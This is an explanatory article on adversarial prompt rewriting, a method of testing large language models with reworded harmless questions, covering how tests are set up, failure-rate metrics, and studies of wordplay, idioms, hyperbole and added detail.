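# Adversarial Prompt Rewriting: How Reworded Questions Expose Failures in Large Language Models

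## What adversarial prompt rewriting is and how a test is set up

Adversarial prompt rewriting is a way of testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A tester takes a question with a known correct response, rewords it so that people can still read and answer it, and checks whether the model now gets it wrong. The questions are harmless (arithmetic, everyday facts, common sense), and testers look for errors of understanding, fact and reasoning. Researchers study similar rewriting of harmful requests separately, as jailbreaking.

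Prompt rewriting is adversarial when testers look for wordings that make the model fail. An ordinary robustness check uses paraphrases without selecting them for failure. This difference affects the measured failure rate a good deal. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks without searching for failures. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.38 percentage points of accuracy, and GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.66. In *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) kept rewriting school maths problems until the model failed. Across five models, they found failing versions of 47% to 94% of the problems each model had first solved. These models were much smaller than Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so the gap between the two studies overstates the effect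 of searching for failures. A failure rate from such a search does not estimate how often ordinary users will meet the error, as Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) note in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* about SaliTrap, their benchmark of questions with hidden impossibilities.

### The parts of a test

A test starts from a seed question, such as "I have a £20 note and the bus fare is £3. How much change should I get?" The tester first fixes the gold answer, £17. A rewriter, who may be a person or another language model, then produces a rewrite, for example "The bus costs £3 and I'm paying with a £20 note. What should the driver hand back?" A verifier, also a person or a model, checks that the rewrite is still a valid test, which here means that £17 is still the only right answer. The rewrite then goes to the target model, the model under test, and a judge labels the reply.

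Verifying and judging are different jobs, though one model often does both. In Hou and colleagues' set-up a single model reads the original problem, its answer, the rewrite and the target model's reply, and returns one of four verdicts: meaning kept or changed, combined with answer right or wrong. Only "meaning kept, answer wrong" counts as a failure. If the rewriter has quietly altered the problem, a "wrong" answer may be perfectly correct for the new wording, and this is the easiest way for a rewriter to look successful. (Usage varies between papers. Some give the name "verifier" to the component that marks answers wrong, which is the judge's job here.)

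The usual headline number is the test failure rate:

test failure rate = (seeds answered correctly at first, then wrongly in at least one valid rewrite) ÷ (seeds answered correctly at first)

Suppose a target model answers 80 of 100 seeds correctly, then gets 20 of those 80 wrong when they are reworded. The failure rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. It excludes the 20 seeds the model originally got wrong, because a wrong answer to a rewrite of one of those can't be attributed to the rewording. Accuracy after the test is the original accuracy times one minus the failure rate, so here it falls from 80% to 60%.

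### From word swaps to models that rewrite their own tests

The method grew out of attacks on text classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "positive review" and "negative review". TextBugger (2018) put typos in the words that most affected the classifier's output. TextFooler (2019) and BERT-Attack (2020) replaced such words with synonyms or near-equivalents, and CheckList (2020) added random web addresses and user handles to the text. AdvGLUE (2021) collected examples from such attacks into a fixed test set. PromptRobust (2023) applied the same kinds of typos, synonyms and style changes to prompts for large language models.

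Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, objected that examples built to fool an older classifier are a poor measure of a newer model. Their method, PromptAttack, makes the target model its own rewriter. The tester gives it a prompt in three parts:

- the original text with its correct label;
- an objective, which is to write a new version that means the same but that the model will label differently;
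- guidance on how to do it, drawn from nine small edits at the level of characters, words or sentences (change at most two letters, add at most two neutral words, paraphrase the sentence, and so on).

A filter then removes versions that differ too much from the original. For character and word edits, it allows changes to at most 15% of the words, and it also requires a minimum BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close two texts are in meaning. The success rate counts only texts that the model labelled correctly before they were changed.

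The strongest version of PromptAttack had an average success rate of 48.34% against GPT-3.5, compared with 25.51% for AdvGLUE. In one case, just adding the emoticon ":)" changed the model's answer. The 48.34% rate is partly due to repeated attempts, because the strongest version tries all nine edits on each text and keeps one that works. Single edits succeeded roughly 3% to 17% of the time. From 2025 on, researchers deliberately built repeated attempts into their methods. Some, such as Hou and colleagues, used automated loops in which the rewriter gets feedback and tries again. Others searched through possible wordings, as Wang and Huang (2026) did in *Dive into Ambiguity*.

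### Tests where the answer stays and tests where it changes

A tester can reword a question so that the model should give the same answer, or so that it should give a different one. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, applied this distinction to dialogue systems and called the two kinds of change "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change". Replacing "How old are you" with "What's your age" should not change the reply, but replacing "I want some coffee" with "I don't want some coffee" should. Metamorphic testing, a software engineering method that dates from 1998, is a more general version of the idea. Terragni (2026) explains in *From Untestable to Testable* that the tester asks how outputs should "change (or stay the same)" after a systematic change to the input.

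Both tests are necessary because the same system can be too sensitive to wording and not sensitive enough to meaning, as Niu and Bansal found with a system trained on technical-support chats. They measured how well the technical verbs in its replies matched those in the real replies. The system scored 5.94 on normal input and 4.25 when a second model paraphrased the input. When they negated the input's main verb, it scored 6.06, so its replies still matched the real replies about as well, although the user was now saying the opposite.

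A rewrite is meaning-preserving when its gold answer is the same as the seed's. Romanou and colleagues add that it must not remove anything a reader needs to find that answer. What such a test can show is that a model's success depends on phrasing, and their paper has a neat way of separating this from plain difficulty. Put the questions in rows and the wordings in columns, and enter 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each question let p be the share of wordings that the model answers correctly. Then

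total variance = variance of p across questions + average of p(1 − p)

The first term measures how much questions differ in difficulty regardless of wording. The second measures sensitivity to wording. A question adds nothing to the second term if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and adds the maximum, 0.25, if the model gets it right in half its wordings. When the changes included typos and stray characters as well as paraphrases, the second term made up as much as half of the total for some models. That share is an upper bound on the effect of wording, because each wording was run only once and a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

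A meaning-preserving test cannot show that a model understands what it reads. Niu and Bansal tested a second dialogue system, built to find an entry that two databases share, and none of their rewordings made it perform worse. It turned out that the system used only the names of the entries and ignored the rest of the language. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about current models, since one that produced generic, template-like answers would appear perfectly stable.

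Answer-changing tests edit a question so that its correct answer changes, which makes an unchanged response a warning sign. They grew out of contrast sets in language research, which are small edits to existing test items that change the right label. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed scoring models on consistency across such items instead of accuracy on isolated ones. *ReverseMath* (2026), which turns maths problems around so that they have a new answer, reports that models sometimes still give the old one. In one case the original answer was 20 and the new one was −1. The model computed 100 − 101 = −1, wrote that a number of feet cannot be negative, and then wrote "100-|-1|=20", which is hard to explain as an arithmetic slip. Models did this more often on older benchmarks, whose problems are more likely to have been in the training data, so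 memory of the original is a plausible cause.

Many answer-changing tests use trap questions, where the obvious answer is wrong because a premise is false or because someone has altered a familiar problem. A model can pass these tests by challenging every question, including sound ones. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) describes a Llama model that, when instructed to challenge premises, disputed 74% of false ones but also 57% of sound questions. In one case it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. A Qwen model disputed 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions, so it did not distinguish between them. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found across four benchmarks and several model families that methods that do better on questions with false presuppositions tend to do worse on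 normal ones. They also labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found a false presupposition in only about 13%. When results were weighted by that share, simply answering the question beat every special method.

So a trap score needs ordinary questions beside it, preferably near-identical ones. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) pairs sound requests for recommendations with versions that contain a single flaw. Eleven models wrongly challenged only 0.55% of 4,400 sound requests and caught 49.45% of the flawed versions. These models erred towards trust, the opposite of the Llama and Qwen results. The instruction to challenge is probably one reason for the difference. Another may be that *RPCBench* gives the model the evidence against a flawed request, so the model does not have to recall the relevant facts.

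### Choosing seed questions

A good seed has a clear gold answer, and the rewriter should know it. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), a rewriter that wasn't given the gold answer ("American") turned a question about someone's nationality into one about their ethnic background. Across a whole set of questions, exact-match accuracy was 37.0% on the originals, 36.4% on paraphrases written with the gold answer, and 27.4% on paraphrases written without it. A tester who used only the paraphrases written without it would have blamed the model for a drop of nearly ten points that came mostly from bad paraphrasing.

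Metamorphic testing needs no gold answers because it compares the two replies with each other. Its main attraction is that it saves the work of producing those answers. But it misses errors when both replies give the same wrong answer, and false alarms are common. Terragni's group checked 937 apparent failures by hand and judged about 62% of them real. In the others, the rewording had changed the meaning, or the two replies differed but were both acceptable. Arithmetic problems avoid much of this because their answers are standard, which is one reason so many robustness studies use them.

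The target model should also answer the seed correctly before any rewriting. Hou and colleagues drew 300 school maths problems for each target model from those it had already solved. One correct answer may be luck, so it is safer to ask the seed question several times. This selection also gives each model its own set of seeds, so the models' failure rates are based on different questions. The weakest model Hou and colleagues tested solved 45% of the original problems and the strongest 92%, so the weakest model's set presumably contains a larger share of easy problems.

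For a trap question, the tester has to check more than whether the model gets the seed right. A model that answers £17 has shown that it can subtract, but not that it knows what a bus driver will accept as money, so that knowledge needs a separate check. Wu and colleagues ran a similar check afterwards on models that had complied with an impossible request despite noticing the problem. When they removed the surrounding task, they could often draw out the relevant common sense.

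Their other requirement is that a trap must not contain a "sub-task escape", an independent side task that the model can complete while ignoring the difficulty. Suppose the passenger has only a photograph of a £20 note, and the rewrite reads "What is 20 minus 3, and will the driver take my photo?" A model can answer "17" to the first half and barely address the second, which leaves the judge with no good way to label the result. If the rewrite doesn't ask for the sum separately, the model has to deal with the photograph or fail.

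### Four techniques

Researchers classify rewriting techniques in different ways. Wang and Huang's labels, for example, include ambiguity, presupposition, overelaboration and framing. Grouping the techniques by how they change the question gives four, which partly overlap with those labels.

Wordplay rewrites use a word with more than one meaning, such as "change" (coins or a fresh set of clothes) or "note" (money, a message or a musical tone). The rest of the question must still make clear which meaning is right. Otherwise, the question has more than one right answer and cannot show whether the model misread it.

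Exaggeration inflates size, certainty or detail. A rewrite might call the fare "an outrageous, wallet-emptying £3" or put a long account of the journey before the question. Such details can act as distractors, which invite reasoning but have no bearing on the right answer. The rewrite keeps the facts that determine the gold answer. Changing £20 to £20,000 would create a different sum, and a wrong answer to it could not be attributed to exaggeration.

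Category blurring treats a thing as a member of a class it does not belong to. The photograph of the £20 note is an example, and SaliTrap has a similar item in which someone offers a photograph of banknotes as legal tender. Wordplay differs because it relies on a second sense of a word, as when "note" means a musical note, whereas a photograph of a banknote is not a banknote in any sense.

Counterintuitive framing presents a case where the usual answer is wrong even though everything in it is what it appears to be. Suppose the fare machine on the bus accepts notes but never gives change. A passenger who pays the £3 fare with a real £20 note should expect nothing back. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) applies this framing to the Monty Hall problem, the game-show puzzle in which a contestant does better by switching doors, using a version where the right answer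 is to stay. The usual answer of £17 is also wrong in the photograph example, but there the mistake is about what the object is rather than which rule applies.

Wordplay and exaggeration normally leave the gold answer at £17, so they produce meaning-preserving rewrites. Category blurring and counterintuitive framing normally produce trap questions, and the tester has to set a new gold answer for each one before testing the target model.

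## Rewriting with wordplay and double meanings

A wordplay rewrite puts a word or phrase with two readings in a context where only one makes sense, then adds a cue that points to the other. The bus question becomes "I paid the £3 fare with a £20 note, then got changed on the bus. How much change did the driver give me?" The fare and the driver show that "change" means money, while "got changed" is the cue for clothes. The gold answer is still £17, so a model that replies "None, you brought your own clothes" has followed the cue to the wrong reading.

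This rewrite is flawed, however, because a model might take "got changed" to mean that the passenger got the note changed into coins and still answer £17, so the judge would miss the mistake. A better rewrite would lead to a different answer for each reading. Suppose the passenger hands the driver "a £20 note and a note from my mother". The change from a £3 fare is still £17, but a model that takes both notes for £20 notes will answer £37.

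The rewriter should also write a control, because "got changed on the bus" adds a detail as well as a double meaning. The control could be "I paid the £3 fare with a £20 note, then put on a jumper." If the model fails on both versions, the pun probably isn't the cause.

### Four kinds of double meaning

Each example in this table ends with "How much change did the driver give me?", and the answer is always £17.

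| Kind | Source of the two readings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pun on sense | One word with two meanings | "I paid the £3 fare with a £20 note, then got changed on the bus." |
| Pun on sound | Two words that sound alike | "It was only fair that I paid the £3 fare, so I handed over a £20 note." |
| Ambiguous structure | Two ways of grouping the words | "The fare was £3. I paid the driver with the £20 note." |
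| Idiom read literally | A set phrase and its separate words | "I had a £20 note and a penny. I paid the £3 fare with the note, then the penny dropped and rolled under a seat." |

In *Pun Unintended*, a study of how well models recognise puns, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) call puns on sense "homographic" and puns on sound "heterographic", since the two words in a sound pun are spelled differently. One of their examples is "I bought a boat because it was for sail", which has "sail" where the reader expects "sale". In a test question, a swapped spelling like this also looks like a typo, so a wrong answer could come from either the pun or the apparent typo.

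The best-studied cases of ambiguous structure are garden-path sentences, which lead readers to group words wrongly and then have to regroup them. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers naturally start by taking the deer as what the man hunted. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, asked people and 31 models questions about such sentences (here, "Did the man hunt the deer?", where the right answer is "no"). GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting scored 46.8% on garden-path sentences, compared with 93.7% on other difficult structures. On a high setting, its score rose by between 29 and 55 points on each of the four garden-path types.

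People scored only 25.8% on the garden-path sentences, but they saw one word every half second and couldn't go back, which is much harder than ordinary reading. A rewriter should still be wary of this technique, because people must be able to answer a valid rewrite. Some of the gold answers are also debatable. The sentence about the deer leaves open what the man was hunting, so "no" is arguably too strong.

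Idioms look more promising, because models are much better at the figurative meaning than the literal one. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) placed idioms from 18 languages and dialects, excluding English, in sentences and dialogues, and asked models to choose between four meanings. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, GPT-5.2 scored 97.0% when the context called for the figurative meaning and 35.2% when it called for the literal one. Part of this gap may come from the question, "What does the phrase … mean?", which invites the dictionary definition whatever the context. A model that defines "the penny dropped" as "someone finally understood" might still recognise from the context that a coin fell. In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Oh,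 Huang and colleagues (2025) give some support for this. They traced how models process idioms and found one internal pathway that favours the figurative reading and another that favours the literal one, so both remain available.

### Do models get the joke?

Much of the evidence on wordplay comes from jokes, not from reworded questions. An early source was Ruozhiba, a Chinese forum whose name means roughly "idiot bar", where people post absurd questions and remarks for fun. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Meet Cunning Texts*, gathered 9,927 posts and kept 834 of them for a benchmark called FLUB. (The forum later supplied another benchmark, RuozhiBench, which consists of trap questions.)

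FLUB has eight types of text: false analogies, lame jokes, phonetic errors, ambiguity, paradoxes, factual errors, reasoning errors and word games. One word game is the argument that, because the human body is 70% water, seven people in ten must be water in disguise. Reasoning errors make up 53.4% of the set, word games 28.7% and phonetic errors 0.6%, so FLUB is only partly a test of wordplay.

It sets three tasks:

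- Choose the correct explanation of a text from four options. GPT-4-Turbo, the best model, got 79% right, and people got about 93%.
- Name the type of trick. Models had F1 scores (a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken labels, here out of 100) of at most 14.4. People scored about 64, and random guessing 7.9.
- Explain the text freely. GPT-4 marked the explanations out of 10 and gave GPT-4-Turbo an average of 8.95.

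Scores for naming the trick were very low, partly because FLUB's labels overlap. It defines "ambiguity" as changing the meaning of a word that has several, and "word game" as mistakenly changing the meaning of words. The marks for explanations were probably generous. On a sample of 50 texts, GPT-4 gave GPT-4-Turbo's explanations an average of 8.60, while human markers gave them the equivalent of 7.12. Asking models to reason step by step didn't reliably help, and several of the smaller ones got worse at choosing the correct explanation. All of these models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

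Zangari and Marcuzzo tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, recognise puns or just text that looks like a pun. In the test portion of an existing collection, 173 items contained one of six stock patterns, such as "Old … never die, they just …", and 171 of those were puns, so a model could do well by spotting the pattern. Their first new test set, PunnyPattern, removes this shortcut. It has 1,200 sentences built on the six patterns, and only half of them are puns.

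Their other test set, PunBreak, takes 200 real puns and ruins each in four ways. The pun "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" works because "dragon" sounds like "drag on". The ruined versions replace "dragon" with:

- "wyvern", which is close to it in meaning;
- "prolong", which is close in meaning to "drag on";
- "brag gone", which sounds similar;
- "tick", which is random.

PunBreak also includes the 200 original puns and 100 random sentences.

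Zangari and Marcuzzo report that average accuracy was 15% lower on PunnyPattern than on existing puns, and 50% lower on PunBreak, in relative terms. Their detailed results, averaged over all seven models and four prompts, show accuracy of 83.4% on existing puns, 70.9% on PunnyPattern and 42.0% on PunBreak, so the drops are 12.5 and 41.4 percentage points. On PunBreak, the models recognised nearly all the real puns but averaged only about 24% on the 800 ruined ones, because they kept labelling them as puns.

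Native English speakers then reviewed 80 of these false alarms from each of three models. GPT-4o got a word's meaning wrong in only 9 of its 80, but in 66 it proposed a double meaning that the context didn't support. One model explained the "wyvern" sentence as a play on "wizen", which means to dry up and has nothing to do with long fairy tales. So these models mostly got the words' meanings right but misjudged whether the context called for a second meaning.

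*Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) leaves out humour and asks models whether sentences are ambiguous. "The man saw the woman with the telescope" is ambiguous because either of them could have the telescope. Replacing "telescope" with "book" leaves only one plausible reading. The test set has 1,529 sentences, made by changing words or word order in 40 originals whose ambiguity lies in structure, word meaning or sound. Four small models, with about 7 billion parameters each, scored between 36% and 52.5% on the sentences testing structural ambiguity. The top scorer, Gemma, answered "yes" to almost everything.

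Karamolegkou and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. At the last noun and the final punctuation mark, the probes separated ambiguous from unambiguous sentences with at least 90% accuracy. This suggests that the activations contained information that the models' answers didn't reflect. But the result rests on just 142 variants of the telescope sentence. A probe could do well on that set by separating things people see through from things they don't, without detecting ambiguity in general. The probes also reached 60% to 70% accuracy at the first noun and verb, which come before the word that decides whether the sentence is ambiguous, so the 90% is less impressive than it would be against a baseline of 50%.

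### Newer models and newly written wordplay

Results from 2026 are much better, at least for the strongest models. *Reasoning or Memorization* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models on xiehouyu, Chinese sayings in which the speaker gives the first half and the listener works out the rest. "Confucius moving house" leads to "nothing but books", and since the words for "book" and "lose" are both pronounced shū, the saying means "nothing but losing". Linguistics students wrote new sayings, and 243 passed a quality check. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct meaning from four options 92.6% of the time, compared with 68.6% for native speakers.

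The study also included obscure sayings from a dictionary. Native speakers did about as well on these (71.5%) as on the new sayings. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 95.8% on the obscure sayings and 64.9% on the new ones, probably because it had memorised many of the obscure ones. Well-known puns may inflate results in the same way, so testers have good reason to write new ones.

*Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested models on puzzles from the website Puzzling Stack Exchange. On the 44 tagged as wordplay, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 85.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.4%. These puzzles were written to be hard, so the scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions that someone has reworded, and 44 puzzles is a small sample. Some wrong answers are also understandable. None of the nine models solved a riddle that begins "I'm gone before you know it, yet I go on and on", whose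 accepted answer is "pi/pie". GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both answered "time", as many people would.

### From missing a joke to getting the answer wrong

A model that can't explain a pun can still correctly answer a question that contains one, provided the rewrite preserves the question's meaning. To answer £17, the model only has to use the right meaning of "change", which it can do without detecting the other meaning. In most of the PunBreak errors, the model instead identifies a joke where there is none. That would make its answer to the bus question wrong only if it then responded to the joke instead of the question.

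The inference is stronger when the question itself is the joke. One FLUB text asks whether beginner swimmers who are afraid of choking can leave their heads on the shore before getting in. GPT-4-Turbo replied with advice on practising breathing at the water's edge. Because it missed the joke, it didn't give the right answer, which is that people can't take their heads off. However, most wordplay rewrites aren't trap questions like this one.

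The two abilities also seem to go together when a sentence's structure is ambiguous. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, had models paraphrase garden-path sentences and answer questions about them, and the results of the two tasks mirrored each other. This is expected, because both tasks depend on grouping the words correctly. Explaining a pun is different because it requires two meanings at once.

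The evidence on puns themselves is limited. In FLUB, models that were better at choosing explanations also tended to write better ones, but both tasks are about explaining. Hu and colleagues also tested explanations, and Kimi-k2 identified the key sound-alike word in 67.5% of the new sayings they sampled. But they used older models for the explanations than for the multiple-choice test, so the two sets of results can't be compared item by item. The probe results in *Trick or Neat* count somewhat against the inference, since they suggest a model can fail to report an ambiguity that its activations reflect.

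A direct test would give one model the seed question, the wordplay rewrite and the jumper control, then ask it to explain the pun. The results would support the inference if the model answered the controls correctly and gave wrong answers mainly on the puns it couldn't explain.

### What translation loses

Most wordplay disappears in translation. In French, the passenger's coins are "monnaie" and getting changed is "se changer", so the translated bus question has no pun. The answer is still £17, but it is now an ordinary question with an irrelevant detail, so a correct reply is no evidence that the model can handle double meanings.

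FLUB has several Chinese texts whose wordplay is lost or weakened in English. In one, a teacher has marked a sentence as ungrammatical, and the writer asks whether to give it antibiotics. The Chinese term for an ungrammatical sentence literally means "sick sentence", but the English version uses "grammatically wrong", which leaves the antibiotics unexplained. Another text relies on the Chinese name for Captain America, which can also be read as "long queues in America". The English version adds this second meaning in brackets, which explains the joke but would also give a model the answer. Jokes about faulty reasoning translate much better. For example, a text about someone who has forgotten which cash machine they paid their money into works just as well in English. A translated set of trick texts therefore keeps more of its bad logic than its wordplay, so a model's scores in the two languages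 don't measure the same thing.

Writing new wordplay in each language from the same seed is safer, although some languages have more material than others. Almheiri and colleagues found literal uses for all 300 of their Chinese idioms, about a third of the Yoruba idioms and none of the 100 Vietnamese idioms. The work also needs native speakers. GPT-5 drafted the dialogues for that study, but annotators had to rewrite almost all of those in Yoruba, Minangkabau (a language of Indonesia) and Emirati Arabic.

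## Rewriting with exaggeration

A rewriter can exaggerate a question by inflating an amount, the surrounding detail or the speaker's certainty. For example, "I waited a thousand years for this bus. The fare is £3 and I have a £20 note. How much change?" inflates the length of the wait. The gold answer is still £17 because the wait doesn't affect the change. A model fails if it takes the wait literally and replies, for example, that such an old note is no longer legal tender.

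### Inflating an amount

The rewriter first marks the figures that the answer depends on, here £3 and £20, and leaves them unchanged. The rewriter then exaggerates something else so much that nobody could believe it. "I waited an hour" isn't exaggerated enough, because it may be true. Finally, the rewriter adds a literal control, such as "I waited twenty minutes for this bus."

The control should match the rewrite in length and wording. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could tell if one sentence followed from another, and found that sentence length and shared words affected the results more than the metaphors did. A person should also read the control, because models that wrote literal paraphrases for that study sometimes left metaphors in.

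The thousand-year rewrite has the same weakness as "got changed on the bus", because a model that takes every word literally can still answer £17. A better version is "This bus costs a million pounds! The driver wants £3 and I have a £20 note. How much change should I get?" A literal reader would say that £20 isn't enough. If the rewriter cuts "The driver wants £3", a million pounds is the only fare in the question, and £17 is no longer the right answer.

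Most research on hyperbole does not study exaggeration as a way of rewriting prompts. *A Comparative Study of Hyperbole Detection Methods* (Gargova, Grigorova and Mitkov, 2025) and *Enhancing Hyperbole and Metaphor Detection with Their Bidirectional Dynamic Interaction* (2025) both treat hyperbole as a labelling task, where a program decides whether a sentence is hyperbolic. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested how well models infer what speakers mean and found them more likely than people to take conversational remarks literally. It covers eight types of language, including irony and metaphor but not hyperbole.

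*Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest test, which reuses an experiment that Kao and colleagues ran on people in 2014. Someone has bought a kettle, a watch or a laptop, and a friend asks whether it was expensive. The buyer says, for instance, "It cost $10000." The model then rates how likely the item is to have cost various amounts. When the item is a kettle, people tend to conclude that it cost much less than $10,000 and that the buyer is complaining. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the figures more literally. Their ratings correlated with people's at only 0.37 to 0.53, and only Claude consistently became more likely to infer exaggeration as the stated price rose.

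Ignorance of prices wasn't the reason, since the models' estimates of what such items normally cost had correlations of about 0.9 with people's. Tsvilodub and colleagues put those estimates into a formula for how a listener interprets a speaker:

P(price, feeling | words) ∝ sum over goals of P(words | price, feeling, goal) × P(price) × P(feeling | price) × P(goal)

The feeling is whether the buyer thinks the item is expensive, and the goal is to convey the price, the feeling or both. A buyer who only wants to complain can say "$10000" whatever the kettle cost, so the words are compatible with an ordinary price. Because hardly any kettles cost $10,000, P(price) then makes the ordinary price much more likely. When the formula used the models' own estimates of prices and feelings, its results correlated above 0.9 with people's judgements, although the researchers had tuned two of its settings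 to the human data. So the models apparently had the knowledge to spot the exaggeration but didn't use it.

A worked example of this reasoning raised the correlations to between 0.56 and 0.60. But the example explained that a "$1000" toaster was an exaggeration, which largely revealed the answer.

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings accounted for 39% of the variation in people's ratings, while those of a new group of human participants accounted for 79%. The 39% corresponds to a correlation of 0.62, which suggests some progress, although the scoring differs. The result also pools exaggerated prices with ordinary ones. In the example that *CogGym* highlights, a buyer says that a laptop cost $51. Gemini accepted this price in every run, while people put the chance that the laptop cost exactly $51 at only about 19%. Gemini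 failed to doubt a low price, so the example provides little evidence about how models handle hyperbole.

None of these studies tests whether adding hyperbole to a question about something else changes the answer, so the evidence on exaggeration is mostly about detail and certainty. The best models of late 2026 are very unlikely to be misled by the thousand-year wait.

### Adding detail

To inflate detail, the rewriter keeps the figures and the final question and builds a story around them. The rewriter then checks that the answer stays the same when the story is removed. Giving the driver a cold adds a distractor, but saying that the driver accepts only the exact fare changes the problem, because the passenger can no longer expect £17 back. Extra numbers, which SaliTrap also tests, need particular care because the rewriter must make sure they don't belong in the calculation.

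Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (first released as *Break-the-Chain*), tried this on 100 programming problems. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrote each problem in seven ways, four of which add or replace detail:

- storytelling, which turns the problem into an adventure but leaves its technical sections alone;
- gamification, which gives the task to players or robots;
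- domain shift, which changes the subject, so that a list of whole numbers becomes "daily revenue";
- distracting constraints, which add supposedly irrelevant conditions, such as "input is a palindrome".

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the rewrites from 1 to 10 on how well they preserved the original logic. Nine models then wrote code for the problems, and the stated measure was the share of problems for which a model's first attempt passed every test. The table gives accuracy on the original problems in per cent and the reported changes in percentage points.

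| | Original | Storytelling | Gamification | Domain shift | Distracting constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation score | – | 8.89 | 8.01 | 7.07 | 3.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | +2.4 | +1.9 | −5.2 | +0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90 | −26.6 | −40.0 | −54.3 | −42.1 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 88 | +3.2 | −1.2 | −12.5 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −10.5 | +5.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 71 | +12.0 | +2.3 | −12.7 | −5.9 |
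| Qwen2.5-Coder | 59 | +20.7 | +11.1 | +9.3 | +6.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 54 | +16.5 | +13.4 | +1.3 | +4.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40 | +17.7 | +5.1 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | +25.7 | +18.8 | +3.0 | +18.6 |

On these figures, eight of the nine models did better when the problem was written as a story. Roh and colleagues suggest that models perform below their best on terse problem statements, and that a fuller version can state what the original left implicit. They found 11 problems that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved only after the rewriter had added a "distracting" constraint. Concrete names may also help, since "employee_salaries" is more informative than "nums". Llama gained the most from the stories, possibly because it was also the rewriter and its own prose was easier for it to process.

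But many of the gains may not be real. The paper breaks its results down by difficulty, into what appear to be 33 easy, 50 medium and 17 hard problems, and these figures don't match the overall ones. When the breakdown is added up, only two models improve with storytelling, Qwen2.5-Coder from 59 problems solved to 61 and Llama from 19 to 22. All nine do worse with distracting constraints. The overall figures also include values such as 97.37%, which is impossible on 100 problems that a model either solves or doesn't. Perhaps they are percentages of individual tests passed, which would make the rewrites look more effective. But the breakdown is odd too, because three models have identical medium and hard scores under domain shift and distracting constraints.

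Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy falls sharply in both sets of figures. In the breakdown, it solves 90 of the original problems and 41 of the stories. In one domain-shift example, the task was to raise the priority scores 2, 3, 0, 0, 2 by the smallest possible total so that every run of three neighbouring scores included at least one of 4 or more. Raising the 3 and the last 2 to 4 is enough, a total increase of 3. Claude restated the rule correctly, but its code raised every score to 4, a total increase of 13. Its code for the gamified problems also tended to lack its usual explanatory comments. Roh and colleagues think that comments may steady a model's reasoning, but their absence could equally be a symptom of whatever went wrong.

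A low preservation score makes a failure much harder to interpret. If a rewrite adds the condition that the input is a palindrome, a programmer may sensibly write code that works only on palindromes, which is correct for the rewrite but fails the original tests. The paper has clear cases of this in a separate experiment, where the rewriter reversed the aim of each problem. One original asked how many passengers were over 60, and the reversed version asked how many were 60 or under. Three models correctly answered 1 and failed because the expected answer was still 2. Qwen2.5-Coder passed because its code still counted passengers over 60.

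So the losses on rewrites with distracting constraints, which scored 3.82 on average, are weak evidence of poor reasoning. Claude's losses on the storytelling rewrites, which averaged 8.89, are stronger evidence. But these averages don't show which rewrites were bad, and the scores came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that did worst on the rewrites.

Comparing totals can also hide failures, because a model that solved ten new problems but failed ten it had solved before would seem unaffected by the stories. The test failure rate would count those ten failures.

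### Sounding certain

Here the rewriter changes a true fact into a false one, puts "As we know" in front and adds a question. An example is "As we know, a £20 note is worth £10. The fare is £3 and I'm paying with one. How much change should I get?" The right answer is £17, and a model that accepts the claim will answer £7.

This is a trap question because the claim is false. "As we know, the fare is £3" sounds just as certain but is harmless because it is true. The model must also have grounds to reject the claim. "As we know, drivers on this route don't give change" may well be true, and the passenger probably has better information than the model, so the gold answer becomes nothing.

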